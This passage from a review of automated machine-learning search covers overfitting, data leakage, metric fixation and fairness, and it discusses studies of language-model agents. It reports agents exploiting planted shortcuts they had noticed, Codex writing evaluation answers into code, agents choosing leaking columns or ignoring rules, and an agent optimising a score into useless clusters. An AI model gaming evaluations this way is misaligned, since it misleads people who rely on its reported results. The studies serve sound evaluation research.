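These figures imply gains of 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72, although the paper's text reports 13.0 and 18.4. Either way, the gains are large relative to the standard errors of about four points. The agents that scored themselves did not improve with two more days of searching.

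Three results suggest that overfitting was not the main problem. With the separate scoring program, test performance kept rising for 72 hours. Choosing the final submission on the untouched 10% of the data, instead of the 10% that guided the search, made only a marginal difference, though it should have helped a lot if the agents had overfitted. And a gap of 16.5 points had already opened after three hours, before a long search could have had much effect.

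Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that evaluation noise, rather than memorised data, caused the decline that earlier researchers had called overfitting. Their experiment provides stronger evidence against memorisation than for noise. The new procedure fixed the splits, replaced the agents' scoring code, hid the labels and added a separate selection set, all at once. The gain could have come from removing unlucky splits, faulty code, or both. Telling these apart would require an experiment that fixed the splits but let the agents keep their own scoring code.

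The result also provides little evidence about overfitting by agents that can read the validation labels, because the agents in the successful version could not read them. The researchers expect that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power. It could appear sooner on small datasets. Ten percent of the hospital's 2,500 admissions is 250 admissions, and an accuracy near 80% measured on that many has a standard error of 2.5 points.

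### More reliable validation scores

The most dependable way to choose a better configuration is to reduce the noise in the scores. Repeated cross-validation does this by averaging scores over many splits. For example, repeating five-fold cross-validation five times trains each configuration 25 times, so one unusually easy group of patients has little influence on the average.

Schneider and colleagues measured the benefit of cross-validation in searches scored by ROC AUC, here on a scale of 0 to 100. Compared with a single split, five-fold cross-validation brought the chosen configuration 0.7 points closer to the best one tried, and repeating it five times brought it 0.9 points closer. The effect on the reported score was larger, as the gap between validation and test scores shrank by 3.1 points with five-fold cross-validation and by 4.4 points when it was repeated.

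To search 100 configurations, the hospital would need to train 100 models with a single split, 500 with five folds and 2,500 with repeated five-fold cross-validation. Moving from a single split to five folds brings most of the improvement in the choice of configuration. Having 5,000 cases instead of 500 helped more than either change, by 1.6 points, but few hospitals can collect ten times as many admissions.

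Even cross-validation overestimates the winning model's accuracy. On the four datasets where Schröder and colleagues tried ten folds with SMAC3, the overestimate averaged 1.8 percentage points.

One compromise is to save computation by scoring only the best candidates more thoroughly. Schneider and colleagues describe an AutoML tool, ML-Plan, that searches on part of the training data and then scores its best candidates again on all of it. The hospital could apply the same idea by running five folds on all 100 configurations and the repeated version only on the top ten, which would take 750 training runs instead of 2,500. It could still discard a good configuration that scored poorly by chance in the first round.

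Reshuffling draws a new split for each configuration instead of using one split throughout the search, and it requires no extra training. With a fixed split, a family of similar configurations can look good because they all happen to suit the same 500 patients. If the split changes each time, each configuration would have to suit its own split by chance.

Reshuffling reduces overtuning only in some settings. Across the whole controlled experiment, it made overtuning slightly more likely. When the search used a single split per configuration and ROC AUC as its metric, reshuffling cut the odds of overtuning by about 23% and brought the chosen configuration 0.6 points closer to the best one tried. This was nearly as much as five-fold cross-validation achieved, with a fifth of the training.

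But reshuffling also makes the reported score more optimistic. In the same setting, it widened the gap between validation and test scores by 5.5 points. Each configuration is scored on different splits, so the winner's score owes more to lucky splits, even though the winner is a better model. A hospital that reshuffles should use the validation scores only to choose a model.

### Stopping earlier or choosing differently

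A search can pass its best configuration and end on a worse one, so stopping sooner may help. One rule for Bayesian optimisation ends the search when the largest plausible improvement is smaller than the noise in the best cross-validation score so far. Schneider and colleagues added this rule to HEBO and found that the odds of overtuning fell by about 40%.

However, stopping early gave a worse test score almost as often as a better one, because some searches ended before they had found their best configuration. The rule also depends on an estimate of the noise in cross-validation scores, and no unbiased estimate of that noise exists. The computing time saved may still justify stopping early, but it won't reliably give the hospital a better model.

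Another remedy is to make the final choice on a separate selection set. The search runs on the validation data, and the software then compares the leading configurations on cases that weren't used to find them. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lévesque of 118 datasets in which this made the final models worse. Setting aside the selection cases left less data for the search. AIRA2's selection set barely changed its results. A selection set therefore seems most likely to help when data are plentiful, which is also when overtuning is least common.

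Lévesque had more success with a method that sets no data aside. In Bayesian optimisation, the software can choose the final configuration by the surrogate model's predictions instead of the highest raw score. A configuration that scored well while similar ones scored badly would then lose its advantage. Schneider and colleagues did not test this method in their analysis.

### Hiding the validation labels from agents

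Another option, for an agent that writes its own code, is to score the pipelines it submits without giving it access to the labels or the scoring program. The agent then can't train on those labels or break the score calculation by mistake. AIRA2's large gains are the best evidence for this, but the system changed several other things at the same time.

Brilliantov and colleagues tested hidden labels more directly, using independent attempts with 12 hours per competition, and saw no such gain.

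| Remedy | Chosen submission | Best submission | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Strict validation guidelines in the prompt | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| Hidden validation labels | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |
| A shared baseline pipeline with a common split | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |

The shared baseline closed more than half of the gap, mostly by making the best submission worse. It left the smallest gap of any remedy in the table, but its chosen submission scored lowest. The guidelines had almost no downside, and their chosen submission scored highest, though the advantage is well within the margin of error. The researchers call the whole comparison inconclusive.

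The way each system uses its scores may explain why hidden labels seemed to help AIRA2 so much more. AIRA2 builds new pipelines from earlier ones that scored well, so one false score can skew all the later work. An independent attempt starts from scratch, so a false score can do harm only when the program makes its final choice. The two teams also used different language models, and AIRA2 had eight graphics processors per competition, while the other agents had one.

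Hiding labels leaves the agent with less data to train on and requires a person to write splitting and scoring code for each project. Brilliantov and colleagues relied on code that MLE-bench provided, and they note that their version would be impractical without it. The agent can also still overfit, because it learns something from each score it receives. Returning only whether a pipeline beat the previous best, as Bertran and colleagues did, would give it less information.

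### A test set used once

A test set used once, after the search has finished, cannot improve the choice of pipeline. Like nested cross-validation, it only keeps overfitting during the search from inflating the reported score. Schröder and colleagues advise researchers who compare search methods not to score them on the same fixed ten folds that guided the searches.

The main drawback of setting aside test data is that the data could otherwise have made the search more reliable. The test estimate also has limited precision. With 500 test patients and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% interval extends about 3.5 points in each direction. This is precise enough to cast doubt on a validation score of 84.5%, but not to show whether a remedy has improved the model by one point.

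## Automated search that selects leaked information

Cross-validation, extra validation data and a test set used once protect against overfitting, but they don't stop a search from choosing a column that will be empty when the model has to make predictions.

Suppose the hospital's table of past admissions includes each patient's length of stay. This column helps predict death because many of the patients who die do so within two days, while few survivors go home that soon. On the 500 validation patients, the best forest without the column makes 20 mistakes and the best forest with it makes 14, so the second forest becomes the incumbent. This can happen without a language model or any intention to cheat, because the software keeps whatever raises the score and the table doesn't record that staff fill in the length of stay at discharge.

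On the wards, the length-of-stay column is blank for every new patient. The pipeline fills it with the training average, say six days, just as it would fill in a missing lactate, without raising an error. The forest then calculates each patient's risk as if they would stay six days. Few patients in the training data with six-day stays died, so the forest predicts a low risk for almost everyone.

More validation data would make the search more likely to pick the leaked column, because length of stay does predict death in past records. The second forest leads by six patients in 500, or 1.2 percentage points. With 50,000 validation patients, the lead would still be about 1.2 points, but its standard error would be a tenth as large. The separate test file wouldn't reveal the problem, because it also describes finished admissions.

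### Which leaks inflate scores most

Length of stay leaks information because staff record it after the prediction is due. Information can also leak through preprocessing, choosing models on test data, duplicate rows or shared patients, and splits that ignore time order. Two benchmark studies from 2026 measured several of these leaks by running the same pipeline with and without them. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, made 600 paired comparisons on eight datasets of 150 to 6,366 rows. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* covered 2,047 datasets, plus a separate group with dates. The table gives the average increase in ROC AUC from each leak, in points on a scale of 0 to 100. A dash means the study did not test the leak.

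| Leak | Smaller study | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling with all the rows | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Selecting features with all the outcomes | 1.9 | Near 0, but 1.8 with many features |
| Replacing categories with their average outcomes | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Copying test rows into the training data | 1.5 | Depends on the model |
| Choosing the best of ten configurations on test data | – | 4.0 |
| Ignoring time order | – | 2.3 |

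Sharma's result for rescaling matches Roth's. Sharma also tested filling in missing values with medians from all the rows, which, like rescaling, ignores the outcomes. This lowered the scores by 0.1 points, a difference well within what chance could produce. Sharma warns, however, that other steps that ignore the outcomes can bias a validation score.

Preprocessing that uses the outcomes is more dangerous. For example, the hospital might replace each diagnosis code with the share of patients with that code who died, a method called target encoding. If only two patients have a code and one of them is in the validation data, that patient's own outcome makes up half of the number the model receives. Sharma tested this with a column of random codes, which could not help predict anything. With logistic regression, the column raised the score by 5.9 points when about two rows shared each code,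 and by 0.6 points when about 50 did.

Selecting features by their relation to the outcome does the most damage when there are many features relative to the number of rows. The 1.8 points in the larger study come from datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows. The dataset of the analyst who ranked 300 laboratory columns over 2,500 admissions was just inside that range.

The largest figure in the table overstates the effect of leakage because the study compared the best of ten configurations with one picked at random, and the best of ten often scores higher partly because it is a better model. With 10,000 rows, when luck should be small, the difference was still 3.9 points. Choosing the best of ten random seeds isolates luck better, since no seed has a lasting advantage over another. This raised the score by 13.7 points with 50 rows but by only 0.5 points with 10,000. Selection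 on test data is leakage, but the harm comes from the same luck that causes overfitting, and more data reduces it.

Copying test rows into the training data favours models that can memorise them. When Sharma copied a fifth of the test rows, the score rose by 2.55 points for random forests and 0.65 for logistic regression. An automated search comparing the two would be biased towards the random forest, even if logistic regression did better on new patients.

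Shared patients can have the same effect without any two rows being identical. Imagine that the hospital wants to predict the cost of each admission, and that some patients are always expensive for reasons the table doesn't record. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built an artificial task with this structure:

$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

In the hospital's case, $x$ would hold a patient's recorded features and $b_e$ a personal offset unrelated to those features. If the training data include one of the patient's other admissions, a model can learn the offset from it, which is impossible for a patient the hospital has never seen. Adding rows doesn't help while the same patients are on both sides of the split. Prasad and colleagues gave agents this task and two others with different planted shortcuts. Overall, the agents exploited the shortcuts less often on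 larger datasets, but not on the shared-entity task.

Random splits also hide leakage through time order, because they mix past and future rows in both parts. The 2.3 points in the table are an average over 14 datasets with real dates. On datasets that don't change over time, the effect was close to zero.

Neither study measured the effect of features that become available only after the prediction is due, and these may be the most damaging. In an experiment in *bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for finding leaks, three leaking columns raised ROC AUC by 9.3 points, from 0.717 to 0.810. Splitting the rows at random instead of holding out whole studies added only 3.5 points. But the researchers made at least one of the three columns by adding noise to the outcome, so the size of the effect depends on how much noise they added.

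### Late columns in hospital records

*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested late columns on the same problem as our hospital's, predicting which patients will die during their stay. It used one artificial dataset and two real ones.

| Data | Admissions | Died | Prediction due | Columns that leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, several hospitals | Simulated | About 8% | At admission | Later complications, procedures, length of stay |
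| MIMIC-IV, one hospital | 430,731 | 2.0% | 24 hours after admission | Late laboratory results, procedures, length of stay |
| Chinese records, 12 hospitals | 1,793,961 | 0.5% | At admission | Diagnoses made after admission, procedures, length of stay |

Bao and colleagues took models that used the leaking columns, removed those columns and refitted the same pipeline. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to the average precision described earlier. A random ranking scores about the same as the death rate, so scores are comparable only within a dataset. On the artificial data, the score fell from 0.45 to 0.27. On MIMIC-IV, it fell by 0.38. On the Chinese records, the score of a model built by a small language model fell from 0.28 to 0.14.

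ROC AUC changed much less, by 0.07 on MIMIC-IV, because deaths are rare. If 20 of 1,000 patients die, a model might rank 40 survivors as higher risk than all 20 but get everyone else right. Only 40 of the 980 survivors are out of place, so ROC AUC is 0.96, but the precision-recall score is about 0.20. A leaked column that corrected those 40 would raise ROC AUC by 0.04 and the precision-recall score by about 0.80. A reviewer who looked only at ROC AUC would see a modest improvement and have little reason to investigate.

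Bao and colleagues also ran a plain optimiser, with no language model, that starts with no features and repeatedly adds whichever one raises the validation score most. On the artificial data it selected all three leaking columns in all ten runs, usually adding the first by the third step. Optimising the precision-recall score instead of ROC AUC made no difference, because leaking columns raise that score too. The score helps detect a leak only when somebody compares the model with a version that lacks the column. The optimiser also picked late columns on both real datasets.

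In a September 2026 test, agents built on two hosted language models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, explored the artificial data in Python and then chose the features. When the instructions asked only for the highest ROC AUC, each model selected at least one leaking column in all ten runs. When the instructions added that the prediction would be made at admission and must use no later information, neither model selected one in any of its ten runs. Ten runs without leakage are still compatible with a true leakage rate of up to 31%.

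The first set of instructions did not specify when the prediction was due, so the agents didn't break a rule. Bao and colleagues call this a misspecified objective. A careful analyst might have guessed the problem from the columns, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 apparently did. In three runs without the rule, it confirmed that the late columns raised the score and then left them out. It also did not leak in three runs with the rule. Those runs used a chat interface and different tools, so they are not a fair comparison with the other models. An earlier Claude model had leaked in all four of its runs on a different version of the task.

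In the first batch of DeepSeek runs, seven of the ten answers without the rule were unreadable, so the researchers ran a second batch with more steps allowed and made it their main result. The readable answers in the first batch showed the same pattern, with leaks in all three runs without the rule and in none of the eight with it.

A larger limitation is that no independent experts have validated the benchmark. The researchers know which artificial columns leak because they generated them, but they decided for themselves which columns in the real records count as late. A study with outside clinicians and methodologists is under way. Until its results are available, LeakBench is strong evidence that score-driven selection selects late columns, but weaker evidence of how much damage this does in real hospitals.

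### Leaks that agents write themselves

An agent that writes code can create leaks that were not in the original table. In *SEMPIPES*, Ovcharenko, Boehm and Schelter (2026) looked at published code from AIDE, an agent that writes and revises whole pipelines, and CatDB, which gives a language model a catalogue of the data to work from. Both had produced pipelines that join the training and test rows before preprocessing them. The researchers suspect that the language models learned this from Kaggle code, where it is common.

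Ovcharenko and colleagues give three examples from each system and describe their check as superficial, so it doesn't show how often leakage occurs. That rate is hard to measure because few teams publish the code their agents write. The examples may also be fairly harmless. They mention rescaling and filling in missing values as typical steps applied to training and test data together, and such steps hardly changed the score in the two benchmark studies.

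*Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) describes more serious leaks. The researchers had a language model propose features that might explain why some multi-agent programs outperform others. An earlier search had produced these programs in rounds, and one of the model's first proposals was the round number. Later programs descended from higher-scoring ones, so the round number predicted the score without explaining anything about a program's design. The researchers removed it from the data. Another proposed feature was the average training score for each group of similar tasks. Adding these averages to the validation and test rows again made the predictions look far too good, so the researchers banned features calculated from the scores.

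An agent can also benefit from leaked information even when its pipeline has no leakage. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) distinguishes leakage inside a pipeline from an agent's access to a competition's winning solutions, either while it works or through its language model's training data. Ovcharenko and colleagues note that GPT-4o won no medals in MLE-bench competitions launched after 2022, which they take as a sign that it had been trained on material from the older ones. This kind of leak makes the agent look more capable than it is, but it doesn't necessarily distort the score of a model the agent builds for a hospital.

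### What an explicit rule misses

Telling an agent when the prediction is due takes one sentence, and it worked in every one of the September runs. But it can't affect a plain optimiser, which doesn't take instructions, and some language models don't follow it. In an August 2026 version of the LeakBench test, DeepSeek V3 used late columns in nine of ten runs despite the instruction, and GPT-4o did in four of ten. Bao and colleagues no longer have the detailed logs of those runs.

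Prasad and colleagues found that a rule against leakage made much less difference. They gave seven agents a public score to maximise on tasks with planted shortcuts, and two language models judged whether each final solution relied on the shortcut. Agents exploited shared entities in 82.5% of cases and near-duplicate rows in 72.5%. A rule warning against leakage, duplicates and shared entities reduced the overall rate from 60% to 54%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62% to 38%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro exploited the shortcuts slightly more often with the rule than without it.

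Six of the seven agents mentioned the shortcut or questioned their own method in most of their runs that relied on it, so ignorance doesn't explain their behavior. Asking the agents to assess each experiment's validity as they logged it didn't help.

The two studies used different models, which may account for part of the contrast. The rules also required different things, and in LeakBench an agent could comply by dropping three columns. Dropping the identifier isn't enough in the shared-entity task, because rows from the same entity have nearly identical features and a flexible model can still match them. Agents in that task also had to keep raising a score on public test data that they could not split again. A rule is probably most useful when it specifies a time and the agent can follow it without giving up on its main task.

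### What a filter on column names misses

A name filter removes any column whose name is on a forbidden list, such as `length_of_stay`. Bao and colleagues tested one on the artificial data, where it caught the leak in all ten runs. When they renamed the leaking columns, for example changing length of stay to "severity index", the filter caught none of them. It also missed a late column that had been combined into a new risk score. Renaming did not change the plain optimiser's choices, because it never used the names.

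Broad filters have the opposite problem of flagging legitimate information. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a program searched agents' files and logs for words that might reveal leaked answers. It raised 348 alarms, and a human reader found no real leak among them. One flagged phrase was "ground truth", which the agents used for test cases they had made up themselves. The program was searching logs rather than data columns, but a hospital that removed every column with "discharge" in its name would similarly lose a legitimate field for the date of the previous discharge.

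Clear column names are still worth having. In a small test, an agent based on a Qwen model avoided the late columns in two of five runs with the original names, but in none of its five usable runs with altered names.

### What tracking each feature's origin misses

A provenance check ignores names and uses a record of where each feature came from and when it became available. In LeakBench, a feature $j$ is available if its time $t_j$ is no later than the prediction time:

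$$A_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_j \le t_{\text{pred}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad A_{\text{derived}} = \min_j A_j$$

The second formula covers features built from other features. If an agent combines age, which is available at admission, with length of stay, which isn't, the minimum is 0, so the check rejects the new feature regardless of its name. The check also rejects any constructed feature with no declared source.

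On the artificial data, removing the rejected columns and refitting the model left no late columns in any of ten runs, and renaming made no difference. The precision-recall score fell from an inflated 0.47 to 0.28. Bao and colleagues also built a more elaborate system in which a language model revises its choices after feedback from the check, but concluded that the simple version was enough for this task.

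The check depends on accurate records. When the researchers declared false sources for a leaking feature, the feature passed in all ten runs. Extracting the sources from the code that an agent ran can reduce this risk. The check also doesn't cover ordinary preprocessing leaks, such as an average calculated before the data is split, and finding patients who appear on both sides of the split requires a separate test.

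Wrong times are a more likely problem than false declarations. The hospital's "diagnosis on arrival" column might carry the date of arrival even though staff finalise the billing codes after discharge. The relevant time is when the value last changed, and many tables don't store it. If the hospital has a one-in-five chance of mislabelling each late column as available, and the errors are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one of three late columns gets through.

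Bao and colleagues say an advantage of the check is that it needs no list of forbidden columns. But somebody still has to work out when each original column becomes available, which requires much the same knowledge. A hospital could avoid relying on these labels by saving a copy of every record at the moment of admission and training only on the copies. Length of stay and the final billing codes would then be blank in every row. But the hospital would have to start saving copies long before it could build the model.

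### What human review misses

Nurses, clinicians and coding staff know when each field is filled in and whether it is changed later. No program can reliably infer this timing from the table alone, so the other defences depend on people to supply it. But reviewers overlook things, as the researcher who mislabelled seven of 100 notebooks did, and LeakBench has no results yet on how well clinicians agree about which columns are late. A language model is not an obvious substitute for reviewers. When Bao and colleagues used a small one to judge 22 submissions, its judgements matched their own leakage labels on 86%.

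Reviewers also can't check every new feature an agent constructs over thousands of runs. They can review the original columns once, before the search starts, and record when each one becomes available. The provenance check can then apply those decisions to every feature the agent builds, and reviewers need to return only when the hospital adds a column or changes how staff fill one in.

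## Optimising a score that leaves out what matters

The hospital can still end up with the wrong model after removing every late column, even if its validation and test scores agree. Of the 500 validation patients, 30 died. One forest misses 16 of those deaths and raises 4 false alarms, for 20 mistakes in total. Another misses only 6 deaths but raises 19 false alarms, for 25. Because the search minimises total mistakes, it keeps the first forest, although clinicians who want to find patients in danger would probably prefer the second.

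This is metric fixation, which means optimising the given score without asking whether it measures what is wanted. Write $S(\lambda)$ for the true score of configuration $\lambda$ on new cases, $U(\lambda)$ for its usefulness to the people who will rely on it, and $\lambda_S$ for the configuration with the best true score. The loss from using the wrong score is

$$\max_{\lambda} U(\lambda) - U(\lambda_S).$$

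Overfitting and leakage make a search's estimate of $S$ inaccurate, but metric fixation can occur even when the estimate is perfect. On 50,000 new patients, the first forest would be wrong about 4% of the time and the second about 5%, as on the validation data. The first would miss about 1,600 deaths and the second about 600. More data would only make the search more likely to pick the first.

A test on new data can separate this failure from overfitting. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, asked agents to improve a program that finds Quran verses in speech transcripts. In all three of its runs, OpenAI's Codex wrote answers to individual evaluation rows into the code, with 19 to 41 verse numbers per run. The memorising stopped in a second experiment, which added a held-out test set and three other safeguards. A held-out test exposes memorised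 answers because they are useless on new recordings, but it wouldn't expose the hospital's problem.

### Amazon's twelve weeks of experiments

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a twelve-week project on two systems behind Amazon's book recommendations. Language-model agents ran more than 220 experiments, using a version of the search loop that the researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised.

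System A represents each book as a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, so that books bought by the same customers end up close together. Its score, Recall@6, is how often the six books nearest to one purchase include the customer's next purchase. Engineers had spent four weeks tuning a baseline that reached 3.79%. The agents ran more than 60 new experiments, each taking 9 to 19 hours on several graphics processors.

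System B gives each book a sequence of codes. The first code places the book in a broad cluster, and each further code places it in a finer one. The system's score, weighted coherence, measures how similar the books in a cluster are. The baseline took two or three days to tune and scored 0.348. The agent ran more than 150 experiments, each taking 6 to 52 minutes.

The best version of System A reached 6.90%, or 1.82 times the baseline, and the best version of System B reached 0.735, or 2.1 times the baseline. System A's figure comes from the best of 11 evaluation dates. The average over those dates, 6.18% or 1.63 times the baseline, is a fairer summary. System B's ratio is hard to interpret because assigning books to clusters at random already scores 0.26.

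The table shows how System A's best result changed as the team gave the agents more freedom and more help.

| Set-up for System A | Best Recall@6 | Relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' baseline | 3.79% | 1.00 |
| One agent changing only settings and network design | 3.73% | 0.98 |
| One agent rewriting the training code | 4.17% | 1.10 |
| With a second agent repairing the code | 5.48% | 1.45 |
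| With a third agent suggesting new directions | 6.90% | 1.82 |

Searching over settings and network design did not beat the engineers. The search scored 0.06 points lower, but scores varied much more than that between evaluation dates, so the two were probably about equal. The same kind of search nearly doubled System B's score in its first phase, possibly because System B's baseline had received only a few days of work.

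The table can't show how much each extra agent contributed, because the team didn't assign the set-ups at random. Each came later in the project than the last and could build on earlier discoveries. The evidence for the repairing agent is more direct. On its first use, it fixed 14 faults in one script, including one that would have run a job meant for eight processors on a single processor for more than ten hours. The third agent suggested representing each book by the books that customers buy with it, and the score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% over the next three experiments.

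Both scores are also calculated offline, from past data. Amazon had not yet checked either against what customers did, although online trials were under way. Recall@6 may leave out something important, because it rewards recommending a book the customer would have bought anyway.

### Five recurring failures

Chandran and colleagues group the agents' problems into five failures. They measured them in different units, so the table doesn't rank them by frequency.

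| Failure | System A | System B | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes, timeouts and idle processors | 18% of experiments | 37% of experiments in the worst run | Repair code before running it (A); return to the last good version (B) |
| Repeating experiments that had already failed | About 5 cases | At least 6 cases | Keep notes from one run to the next |
| Making tiny changes to an exhausted idea | 5 or more experiments | 5 or more experiments | A new direction from another agent (A) or a person (B) |
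| Ignoring what an experiment costs | Compute lost in each crash | 10 experiments wasted | The same as for crashes |
| Metric fixation | Not applicable | None of 15 runs met all three usability criteria | Partial remedies only |

The remedies depended on how much a mistake cost. An experiment on System A cost about 760 times as much as one on System B, so it was worth having another agent check System A's code before running it. On System B, the software could just undo a bad change.

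Written notes helped only partly. System B's agent tried training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, even though its instructions stated that this caused overfitting and should not be tried again. In another run, 11 of 30 experiments failed because the evaluation program couldn't finish within its ten-minute limit, and the failures continued until a person stepped in.

### Clusters too small to use

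System B's score was a weighted average,

$$0.5\,L_1 + 0.3\,L_2 + 0.2\,L_3,$$

where $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ are the average similarities between books that share a cluster at the first, second and third levels. Suppose these are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, which gives a score of 0.57. Splitting every cluster into smaller ones might raise them to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, for a score of 0.73. Nothing in the formula counts how many books are left in each cluster.

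The agent raised the score by increasing the number of available codes, which split the books more finely and left many of the deeper clusters with a single book. A customer who browsed to one of these clusters would find nothing else to look at. New data wouldn't have revealed the problem, because tiny clusters of next month's books would be just as coherent. Preventing the agents from editing the evaluation code didn't help either, because this agent raised the score without doing so.

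The team responded by limiting the number of levels, adding a measure of cluster size and explaining in the instructions why each measure mattered. People also reviewed the results between runs. The goal was now to meet three criteria together (coherence, genre purity and median cluster size), but no run did. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the conflict between these criteria is structural, so no amount of tuning would resolve it. This is plausible, because smaller clusters are usually more alike, but 150 experiments on settings and network design can't prove it. A person eventually designed a processing step outside the model, where the agent couldn't make changes.

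Part of the 2.1-fold gain may come from finer clusters. Most of the gain came in the first phase, when the agent enlarged the set of codes, among other changes, and the score rose from 0.348 to 0.691.

A single score can leave out something important as easily as several can, although Chandran and colleagues treat metric fixation as impossible in System A because it had only one score. That score, Recall@6, did not penalise the engineers' baseline for covering only the 17% of books that had a record of being bought with another book. During an experiment on something else, one of the agents proposed using the text of the remaining books to place them among those already covered, and coverage rose 5.8-fold. Nobody had asked for this, and it did not improve Recall@6. The agent could find the gap only because its instructions happened to include coverage statistics.

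An agent can sometimes work on a goal that its score omits, but not reliably. *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (2026) argues that a broken metric should lead to criticism of the measurement and a check of the baseline, rather than more optimisation. Chandran and colleagues never saw their agents question the metric, and they call this an open problem. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and newer models may do better. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, left out LeakBench's late columns without being told to.

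### Fairness as a missing goal

A model with a 5% overall error rate might be wrong about 4% of patients in a large group and 14% in a small one. A search that minimises total error is unlikely to fix this, since the small group barely affects the total.

Before the recent experiments on this problem, Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Fairness be Automated?*, had set out what AutoML could and could not do about it. They describe two common ways to measure fairness between groups. Demographic parity requires the model to give a positive prediction equally often in every group:

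$$P(R=1 \mid A=a) = P(R=1),$$

where $R$ is the prediction and $A$ is the group. Equalised odds requires equal rates of true positives and of false positives. If the groups are age bands, demographic parity would make the hospital flag the same share of 30-year-olds as of 80-year-olds as likely to die. Even a perfect model would fail that test. Equalised odds would instead require the model to catch the same share of deaths in both bands and to raise false alarms for the same share of survivors.

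Weerts and colleagues conclude that software cannot automate fairness but can help people work on it. One of their reasons is that a fairness measure can leave out what matters. A company could satisfy demographic parity by interviewing the least qualified women who apply, none of whom would get the job. A model could equalise false alarms between groups by raising more false alarms in the group that had fewer, which helps nobody. Many of the measures also conflict, so satisfying one can rule out another.

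Their other main reason is that much unfairness begins outside the search. Arrest records, for example, may reflect where police patrol as well as who commits crimes. A city can use the same technology to look for benefit fraud or to find people who are entitled to benefits and haven't applied. Changing the hyperparameters can't correct skewed records or a city's choice of what to use the technology for.

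Weerts and colleagues also argue in favour of the tools. Many teams never consider fairness because they lack the time or expertise, and a tool that reports fairness makes it easier to consider. A fair model built for one setting can't simply be moved to another, but the search can be rerun on the new data. They also cite evidence that tuning ordinary algorithms with a fairness constraint can work as well as using algorithms designed to be fair.

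Simões and Correia (2026), in *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, added three fairness measures to an AutoML score and ran it 150 times on each of three datasets. They report that fairness improved by 14.5% on average and predictive performance fell by 9.4%. However, the individual changes listed in the paper average about 10.5% and 11.5%, a smaller gain for a larger loss. The results also varied widely. On the credit-card data, the gap in positive predictions between groups fell from 0.49 to 0.34, but the share of positive cases that the model found fell from 37% to 26%. One of the three fairness measures got worse on the other two datasets.

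*Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2026) tested whether asking agents for fairness is enough. Two agents, AIDE and MLZero, built skin cancer classifiers from photographs labelled with skin tone. Each agent ran seven times with each of four sets of instructions. The first didn't mention fairness, the second added "Be fair towards skin tone", the third specified a fairness measure, and the fourth also suggested methods.

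AIDE ignored the skin-tone column under the first two sets of instructions. When the instructions specified a measure, three of its seven pipelines included steps to improve fairness, and when they suggested methods, all seven did. These steps didn't make the results fairer. The models often did little better than guessing on photographs of the darkest skin, and giving these more weight in training didn't change that. Every pipeline's ROC AUC was at least 10 points below that of a panel of dermatologists, and pipelines written by experts were more accurate and fairer.

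The agents used 2025 language models such as GPT-4.1, so agents with current models might do better. But the experiment suggests a limit to what instructions can achieve. Making a model fair is harder than dropping a few late columns, and an agent may not have the data to do it.

*FairAgent* (Dai and Zhang, 2025) is more optimistic. It presents an agent that checks a dataset for bias and corrects it according to the user's requirements, and argues that the agent removes the need for deep technical expertise. Even if it does, the user still has to supply the requirements.

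Choosing the wrong measure can cause harm even when the calculation is right. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data reflect real disparities. For example, if one group tends to reach hospital later in an illness, its deaths may be easier to predict. Accuracy would then differ between groups even if the model treated similar patients alike.

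A more basic problem is that measured gaps between groups are unreliable when a group is small. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) examined fairness adjustments to finished models in eight domains. One test set, from the COMPAS data on criminal defendants in the United States, had 1,235 people, of whom seven were Asian and one was Native American. The rate of positive predictions for a group of one can only be 0% or 100%, so a single person can determine the largest gap between groups. The researchers repeated their analysis once without groups of fewer than 30 and once with decision thresholds chosen on separate data. In six of twelve comparisons, the adjustment's apparent effect on the gap reversed. An automated search that minimised the original gap would have been optimising mostly noise.

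### Networks that are easier to attack

Accuracy also leaves out how a model behaves when somebody tries to fool it. An attacker can change the pixels of a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network gives a wrong answer. *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (Pang, Xi and colleagues, 2021) compared networks from ten automated design methods with seven designed by people. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the best automated network was 97.2% accurate and the best manual one 96.8%. But the automated networks were generally easier to fool and more vulnerable to other attacks, such as planting false examples in the training data.

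Pang and colleagues suggest that the vulnerability arises from how the search saves time. Training every candidate network fully would take too long, so most methods judge candidates before training finishes, which favours networks that learn quickly. Those networks tend to respond smoothly to small changes, which makes it easier for an attacker to calculate which changes will work. Building deeper networks with fewer shortcut connections between layers reduced the vulnerability somewhat, but made the search slower and the networks less accurate.

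The earlier *On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that automated designs resisted simple attacks better than manual ones on small datasets, but did worse against strong attacks and on the larger ImageNet dataset.

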